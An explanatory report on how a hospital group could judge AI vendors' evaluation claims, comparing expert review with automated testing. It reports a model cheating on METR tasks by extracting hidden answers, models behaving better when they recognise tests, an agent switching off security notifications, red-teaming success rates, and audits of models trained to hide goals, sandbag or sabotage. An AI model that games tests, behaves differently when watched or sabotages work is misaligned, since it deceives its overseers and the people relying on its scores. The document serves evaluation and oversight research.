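CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help attackers. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks and did not state such a purpose. Reporting only one of these tests would have given a misleading picture of the model's safeguards.

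CAISI and UK AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, for cyber abilities only. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and UK AISI caution that they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability only on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. By October, according to Reuters, NIST had described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind leading US systems.

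### Criticism of the choice of tests

DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI found a much larger gap, partly because it chose other tests, including two whose questions are not public. Critics in takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) object that outsiders can't reproduce results from private tests, and that the gap was widest on those tests. The article wrongly cites CTF-Archive as an example, since CAISI lists it as public, but the objection to private tests is still fair. Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, but it means a buyer has to trust the tester.

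CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against picking the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, but that doesn't show the set was a good one. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and abstract reasoning had only one of the nine benchmarks. A single set of visual puzzles could therefore count for as much as all three mathematics tests. A buyer who doesn't need a model for visual puzzles or cyberattacks would get a different ranking from the same data.

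The cost comparisons have a similar weakness. In 2025 CAISI found that a US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but Cybernews noted that the only US model in the cost comparison was the small GPT-5-mini. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. Those averages cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out what a buyer would spend on failed attempts.

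The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap between US and Chinese models, while CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary responded to the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited NIST's judgement of Z.ai's latest model in a report that calls for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

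Still, CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI's cyber tests also support CAISI's placing of GLM-5.2. UK AISI found the model similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks, and to Opus 4.5, which was seven months older, on others. This agreement makes the broad cyber ranking believable, but the size of the lag in months is much less certain because it varies with the kind of task. The hijacking results are more useful to the hospital group than the ranking or the lag, because the note-drafting assistant could be vulnerable to hijacking.

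### What automation does better than people

Automation's clearest advantage is volume. To show that an error occurs in fewer than one draft in 1,000, the hospital group needs about 3,000 cases without that error, which would take a person 500 hours to read at ten minutes each. Software can also try more combinations than a team would attempt by hand. In its hijacking test, CAISI combined 31 attacks, four malicious tasks and three delivery methods, for a total of 372 combinations per model.

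Software also applies the same rules to every case, whereas a tired reviewer may not. The model's answers can still vary from run to run, so testers should repeat cases and save the prompts, settings and harness version so that anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test. A faulty scoring rule will produce the same error throughout the test, which is a reason for clinicians to check some verdicts before the full run.

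A buyer can compare several vendors by testing every product on the same transcripts, with the same definition of an omission. This makes the results comparable even though vendors may count errors differently in their brochures, as the dispute over Pieces Technologies' error rate showed. After testing three vendors, the buyer can add a fourth with little extra work.

An automated test is also easy to re-run after an update, and comparing the versions case by case makes it more sensitive. Suppose the old version of the assistant made serious errors on 20 of 500 transcripts and the new one makes them on 32. If these are treated as two separate tests, the difference between 4% and 6.4% could be due to chance. But if the new version fails on 18 transcripts that the old one handled correctly and fixes only six of the old one's failures, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only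 about 2% of the time. Before blaming the update, the group should run the old version twice to see how many results change without one.

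## Why can a model pass automated tests and still fail in use?

An automated test score can be misleading because of faults in the test questions, the software around the model or the scoring rule. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The score may measure the wrong skill, or leave out the rest of the product and the people who use it. Some of these faults make a model look better than it is, and others make it look worse. Adding test cases narrows the margin of error around a score, but it can't correct a wrong answer key or make tidy transcripts resemble real consultations.

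### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's comparisons, tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. The model receives a description of the fault and the program's code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from a set of 1,699 problems. Three software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500.

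OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that weren't in the description, such as a particular name for a new function, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. For one problem, the description covered only one fault, but the tests checked fixes for three.

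About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, are flawed. If all of them rejected every honest fix, a perfect model would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Leaked answers raise scores. The problems and their original fixes are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of the three reproduced an original fix or the wording of a problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A buyer can't tell from a score how much flawed tests lowered it or leaked answers raised it.

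OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while teams of five engineers counted 249. The engineers were more likely to notice tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The company sells models that are scored on these benchmarks, but its first audit includes examples that other programmers can check.

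Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely but doesn't prevent errors. FrontierMath consists mostly of unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, had second reviewers check a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

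Experts had approved the faulty questions in both cases, so an expert's approval doesn't guarantee that a test is sound. The audits worked better because the experts checked questions that looked suspicious based on software or repeated failures. The hospital group could do the same by asking a doctor to read every transcript on which the assistant failed. The doctor should also read some that it passed, since a lenient scoring rule would hide errors there. New recordings that the group keeps private can't have been in the model's training data.

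Some leaks hardly change a score. Anthropic found three more cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 solved problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A buyer should therefore ask for a corrected score before dismissing a test.

### The software around the model

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows four of these levels and the cost of each run.

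| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long, which is called compaction.

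OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

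Many readers then saw a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead was still large but much smaller than the reports implied.

ARC Prize now publishes both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with its developer's own features. OpenAI recommends relying on tests with those features because its products use them, though such tests also favour its models. Clear labels prevent unfair comparisons, but neither score predicts how well a vendor's product will work. If the note-drafting assistant's software drops the oldest text in a long consultation, the draft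 may omit an allergy mentioned in the first minute, whichever model the vendor uses.

Testing the finished product avoids this mismatch because the test includes the vendor's software. A doctor would notice the missing allergies but might blame the model. A technical reviewer with access to the logs could find the real cause, much as OpenAI's staff did by studying failed games.

### What counts as a success

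A scoring rule can change a result even when the model, harness and answers stay the same. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and it calculated the time horizon in three ways.

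| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged the model's abilities partly from the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI supplied.

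The hospital group could have the same problem without any cheating. Suppose that out of 1,000 drafts for patients with allergies, 20 omit the allergy and 30 mention it in the text but not in the allergy field. The error rate is 5% if the group counts the 30 as failures, 2% if it counts them as successes, and 2.1% if it discards them. If the group's prescribing software reads only the allergy field, all 30 are dangerous and the right figure is 5%.

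A pharmacist would probably know that, but the programmer writing the scorer might not. Experts can therefore choose a better scoring rule, if they choose it before seeing the results. Publishing the score under each reasonable rule shows how much the score depends on the rule. Publishing these scores doesn't help with undetected cheating, which still counts as success.

### Models that recognise a test

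Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Clues can include artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score won't predict its behaviour in use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training had greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, so some of the improvement may have existed only in tests.

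Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models think about whether they are being tested when unprompted, or how often they act on it.

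Findings conflict on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings during programming work. The researchers compared a test with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for an attack. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, so part of the gap between test and real use may come from harder test cases.

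A model may behave better when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

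In other cases the effect seems small. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. These studies used different models and tasks, so a buyer can't correct a score by a standard amount.

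Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is easy, but it misses some cases because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5. Researchers with access to a model's internal computations have made a model behave in a test as it would with real users, but few buyers could do the same.

The most practical remedy is to make tests more realistic. Infobae reports that even then, a model may recognise a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently, and a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, and considers the combination stronger evidence than any one method.

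Human testers don't necessarily avoid the problem. A model responds to the text it receives, and a contrived request can look like a test whether a person or a program wrote it. A nurse who acts out a scripted consultation may give the assistant the same clues as an automated test. A silent trial on real consultations is less likely to give those clues because the cases are genuine, as long as the vendor's instructions to the model don't mention a trial. The hospital group also has less to fear from software that only drafts notes than from an agent that might ignore a warning or take a forbidden shortcut, the behaviours these experiments measured.

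### Scores that measure something else

The assistant's vendor might advertise that its language model passed a medical licensing exam. The score would be evidence of medical knowledge, but the assistant's job is to record what two people said. "Construct validity" is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Almost all had at least one weakness. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because two reviewers assessing the same benchmark agreed only moderately. The review covers nothing published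 after 2024.

The paper gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large ones. Tests can also measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, so a model that knew the answer could fail by formatting it wrongly.

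Safety scores can also miss failures that appear in use. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times, and a vendor's 99% refusal rate on single requests would not show this.

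Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the quality being measured, choosing cases that represent the whole job, and scoring each skill separately. For the assistant, the group could split "accuracy" into three scores, for omissions, inventions and facts attributed to the wrong person. These steps make the results easier to interpret, but they don't establish that the results predict performance in use. To test that, the group could check whether the clinics' signed notes contain more of the types of error on which the assistant scored badly.

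Experts in the job can often catch this fault before anyone runs the test. A practising doctor could see in minutes that an exam contains no consultations. But a test that looks realistic to her may still predict performance in use poorly, so the comparison with real notes is needed even if she approves the test.

### Testing the model without its surroundings

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a system as the whole. Infobae also describes an incident at OpenAI that shows how the system around a model can cause a failure. A user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. Testers who examined the model without the notification system could not have found the problem.

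People's habits can change the outcome just as much. Suppose the assistant omits an allergy from 2% of the relevant drafts. If doctors catch nine omissions out of ten, 0.2% of those signed notes will lack the allergy. If tired doctors catch only half, 1% will, even though the model and its test score are the same. The hospital group could cause this fatigue by using the time saved on typing to add patients to each clinic.

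The remedy is to validate the model locally and then monitor it. Expert reviewers have a clear advantage here because they can watch people work and ask why they do things that way. Software can record that a doctor signed a draft after four seconds, but someone has to ask her whether she was in a hurry, trusted the assistant, or had already checked the text on another screen.

Observation can also distort a trial. Doctors may check drafts more carefully than usual when they know a reviewer is watching, much as a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reviewers could reduce this effect by sampling signed notes from unannounced weeks. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to software or users' behaviour can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. Monitoring can detect such changes, but some of the failures it finds will already have reached patients.

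### Questions to ask about a vendor's score

Suppose the vendor claims that its assistant is "98% accurate on a leading medical benchmark". The hospital group should ask:

1. **What did the model have to do?** The vendor should supply a few complete cases with the model's answers, so that a doctor can compare them with her own work.
2. **Which product did you test?** The answer should give the model's version, the instructions, the settings and the harness, and say how they differ from what the group would receive.
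3. **What counted as correct?** The vendor should explain how it treated partial answers, failed runs and discarded cases, and whether it chose these rules before seeing the results.
4. **Has anyone checked the questions?** Someone should have reviewed the failures and a sample of the passes, and the vendor should know how many questions were faulty.
5. **Could the model have seen the answers?** The group needs to know when the cases became public and whether the developer had access to private ones. OpenAI, for example, helped to fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.
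6. **Did your competitors take the same test?** A comparison is unreliable if the scores came from different harnesses or if the vendor gave its own model more attempts.
7. **How uncertain is the figure?** The vendor should state the number of independent cases and the margin of error, and whether 98% is the average of several runs or the best one.
8. **Did the model recognise the test?** This matters most for products that act on their own. "We saw no sign of it" is useful only if the vendor explains how it looked.
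9. **Who ran the test, and who could change the report?** METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and says that the review changed no conclusions.
10. **What happened when customers used the product?** Error rates from signed notes in a similar hospital would tell the group more than another benchmark score.

A vendor that ran the test itself should have most of these answers on file. If it can't say which version it tested or what counted as an error, the group should disregard the 98%, because nobody could repeat the test.

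## How accurate are expert reviewers and automated tests on the same task?

Neither experts nor software does better on every task. Automated attacks have got past AI models' safeguards more often than manual ones, and the newest AI auditors may be better than people at finding planted faults. In some studies, AI models scoring health advice agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other, but in others they agreed clearly less often. Most of these comparisons are small, and none involves a buyer reviewing a product it might purchase.

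The studies also differ in whether they measure accuracy or agreement. Researchers can measure accuracy when they plant a fault, because they know the right answer. When they ask people to judge a piece of advice, they usually have no answer key, so they measure how often the judges agree, and judges can agree on a wrong answer.

### Breaking into protected models

Crucible is a public website where people practise red teaming by trying to make language models reveal secrets or break their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of its challenges between February 2024 and March 2025, and counted how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it.

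| How the user worked | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 76.9% |
| With automation and by hand | 63.1% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on some of them only a few users had automated anything. Across the whole site, 347 user-challenge pairs involved automation, about 5% of the total.

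The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The automated times are slower partly because the challenges were harder.

The gap in success rates has a similar problem because users chose their own methods. Those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled or more determined than the rest and might have done better by hand too. The researchers also had to infer from the timing and content of the attempts who was using automation. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

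Automation's advantage probably comes largely from making more attempts, with an average of about 470 per automated session and eight per manual one. This is a good reason for the hospital group to include automated attacks when it tests its note-drafting assistant. But each Crucible challenge had one known goal, so the results don't show whether software or people are better at deciding which weaknesses would hurt a patient. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success.

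### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model and not examine its weights or training data, failed.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did on the same exercise. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

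Three of the four teams succeeded, compared with the agents' 42%, but four teams are too few to establish a rate. Their result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The agents' figures come from more attempts but may be too high, because Anthropic used the same exercise while developing the agents. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't.

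More human attempts would be hard to arrange because a team that has learned the answer can't try again, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour and ran an agent 16 times on each. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Nobody gave the same models to human auditors, so these figures can be used to compare tools but not to compare software with people.

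In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), one human team examined ten models for signs that they were deliberately underperforming. The researchers believed people were still the best detectors, but they couldn't calculate a detection rate from a single team.

### A person working with an auditing agent

Anthropic staff tried combining expert review with automated testing in January 2026 (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They prepared five models, three of which they had trained to damage the company's work. An automated tool ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly.

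The tool's summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteur models. The tool had usually scored the conversations that contained evidence of sabotage correctly, but the harmless models also misbehaved fairly often, so the averages didn't show the difference. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

This was one audit by one person, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. The result is still a useful warning about averages, because the hospital group's assistant could have a decent average score even if a few of its drafts were dangerous.

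### People and AI auditors with the same records

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct comparison. For the study, a researcher carried out ten AI experiments honestly, then produced 12 corrupted versions containing 33 planted faults.

Twenty-five people with varying experience carried out 104 audits. They had 90 minutes of working time per audit to examine the full record of one experiment, estimate the chance of sabotage and name the faults. They could use AI tools and run experiments, and they received two audits written by an AI model. The AI auditors received the same records but not those audits, and could not run experiments.

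The table gives the results for the people and two of the models. As with the sepsis scores, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last two columns, a partly correct diagnosis gets half credit.

| Auditor | AUC | Faults fully identified | Score from one report | Score from several reports combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
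| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 45.5% |

The people's AUC was not significantly better than chance. The models did better than the people on every single-report measure, but the 95% intervals for the differences include zero. Shenoy and colleagues therefore say only that the best models "likely" identify more faults. Some of the weaker models tested did no better than the people.

Combining reports raised the scores of both people and models. The human score rose from 21.9% with one audit to 33.9% with two, and to 47.0% with all three to six audits of each record. The models' combined scores come from only two kinds of audit, so the last column isn't a fair comparison. The scores in that column also depend on someone being able to pick out the correct diagnosis when reports conflict. People and models found partly different faults, and one model fully identified two that no person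 had even partly noticed.

A single researcher planted all the faults and tried to hide them, whereas most faults in a hospital product are accidents. About half the records contained sabotage. If only 1% did, about 1.6% of the records that people flagged would be real cases, assuming they flagged at the same rates. These results don't predict how many omissions a doctor would miss in a clinical note, which is much shorter and covers a subject she knows well.

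### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 drafts from the assistant and mark them "safe" or "unsafe".

| | Doctor B: safe | Doctor B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: safe | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Doctor A: unsafe | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Doctor A and Doctor B agree on 92 of the 100 drafts, but most of these are drafts that nearly anyone would pass. Between them, the doctors marked nine drafts as unsafe, and they agreed on only one of those. A model judge that called every draft safe would agree with Doctor A 95% of the time, more often than Doctor B does, but it would be useless because it would never flag an unsafe draft.

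Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each doctor calls 95% of drafts safe. If they did so at random, both would say "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and:

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

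A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The doctors score 0.16, and the judge that passes everything scores 0.

A result with higher raw agreement can have a lower kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. In *JHealthBench-L*, a 2026 study of medical answers in Japan, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. In another study, three language models sorted scoring criteria into types and agreed 80% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.43 because chance alone would have produced 65% agreement.

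Researchers in medicine often report macro-F1 instead. They calculate an F1 score for each verdict and take the plain average, so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. For the verdict "unsafe":

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of drafts both judges call unsafe, and FP and FN count the drafts that only one judge calls unsafe. For the two doctors, the F1 for "unsafe" is 2 ÷ (2 + 4 + 4) = 0.20 and the F1 for "safe" is 0.96, so their macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.58. The judge that passes every draft gets a macro-F1 of 0.49 against Doctor A. *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), two tests of medical models, use macro-F1 because raw figures mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other.

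### Experts and model judges on health advice

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 questions from its own field, with two AI-written answers to each, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 did the same.

OpenAI's HealthBench has a narrower task, testing whether an answer to a health query meets a stated criterion, such as advising emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians and cites OpenAI's results for its model judge, GPT-4.1. *JHealthBench-L* adds a check on 52 of the English cases.

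| Task | Experts with each other | Model judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics: choose the better answer | 75% | 64% |
| Mental health: choose the better answer | 72% | 60% |
| HealthBench: does the answer meet the criterion? | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| 52 HealthBench cases (macro-F1) | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Some of the agreement in the first two rows would occur by chance, so the figures are less impressive than they look. If judges picked each answer half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. The dietitians' 75% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.50, and the model judge's 64% would give 0.28.

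Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four points in both fields. With 25 questions, that may be only one changed verdict. The same instruction lowered its agreement with psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%, though only about ten questions covered clarity.

The experts' written reasons explain some of the gap. They objected to answers that were inaccurate or could do harm, such as one that gave a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Ordinary people recruited online agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, more than the experts did. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models mainly on the preferences of non-experts.

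The judge may have done better on HealthBench because GPT-4.1 is a newer model, or because a stated criterion leaves a judge less to decide than a general question about which answer is better. The studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 60–64% isn't necessarily the limit of what current judges can do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work by Bedi and colleagues in which a panel of model judges scored 0.47 for reliability, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians.

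A buyer can test an automated grader on the buyer's own material. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians score 159 selected test items without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth settled disagreements. The grader passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included their average.

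The first condition is sensible because it requires the grader to fall within the physicians' own range. The second is easier to meet with a small sample, because the interval is wider and so more likely to include the average. A hospital group that copied the method should use only the first condition and separately measure how often the grader misses a dangerous error.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

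Few projects have examined how experts and software share the work of testing a complete product. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's technology regulator, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. Testers had to examine a whole application that was in use or intended for use. They could not work for the organisation that built or deployed it.

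One of the products, which Changi General Hospital uses to summarise medical reports, resembles the note-drafting assistant. The hospital was most worried that it would extract facts wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up. The testing firm SoftServe checked the product against historical data.

People first had to decide which risks to test, a step the AI Verify Foundation calls "a non-trivial exercise". They then had to find suitable cases, because few of the organisations had much historical data. The table shows what the testers used. Most products needed more than one kind of test.

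| Source of test cases | Products |
|---|---|
| Simulated rare or difficult situations | 10 |
| Cases specific to the product | 9 |
| Red teaming | 7 |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 |

Simulated cases needed a person to think of a relevant situation and software to produce many versions of it. Testers used standard benchmarks to check for general risks such as offensive content or weak security, but not to check whether answers drawn from an organisation's own documents were right.

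Human review and model judges were the two most common ways to score the outputs. Testers used model judges because people could not read everything and one judge can handle many kinds of text, but they did not trust the judges unsupervised. The AI Verify Foundation recommends designing model judges carefully and calibrating them against human verdicts, and says that simpler and cheaper methods sometimes work. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

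That conclusion rests on participants' experience. The organisers did not ask to see test results, so they could not check whether human reviewers or model judges had been more accurate. The pilot also did not have several firms test each product independently to see whether they reached the same verdict. Participants wanted standards that would lead different testers to the same verdict, a goal that AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* summarises as "same system, two testers = same outcome".

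No published study appears to compare how much harm patients or customers suffered after complete vendor reviews with how much they suffered after automated evaluation. The surveys of American hospitals measure how many hospitals test their models, but not how many patients avoid injury as a result. Because serious harm is rare, a comparison would have to follow many organisations for a long time. It would also have to account for other precautions, since an organisation with careful reviewers is probably careful in other ways.

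### How expert reviewers go wrong

Expert reviewers usually see too few cases to find rare errors reliably. If 2% of the assistant's drafts contain a serious error, even a doctor who never misses one has a 36% chance of finding none in 50 drafts.

Auditors also miss other faults after finding one, possibly because they stop too soon. In one of the corrupted experiments that Shenoy and colleagues used, four of five auditors fully identified one major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major faults. Auditors often reported a correct diagnosis with low confidence and listed it among wrong ones, so readers of the report might not have known which to act on.

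None of these studies measured fatigue properly. The auditors' AUC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, so there was no sign of fatigue in that time, though the rise could be due to chance. Reviewers may be much more tired by their fortieth note of the day.

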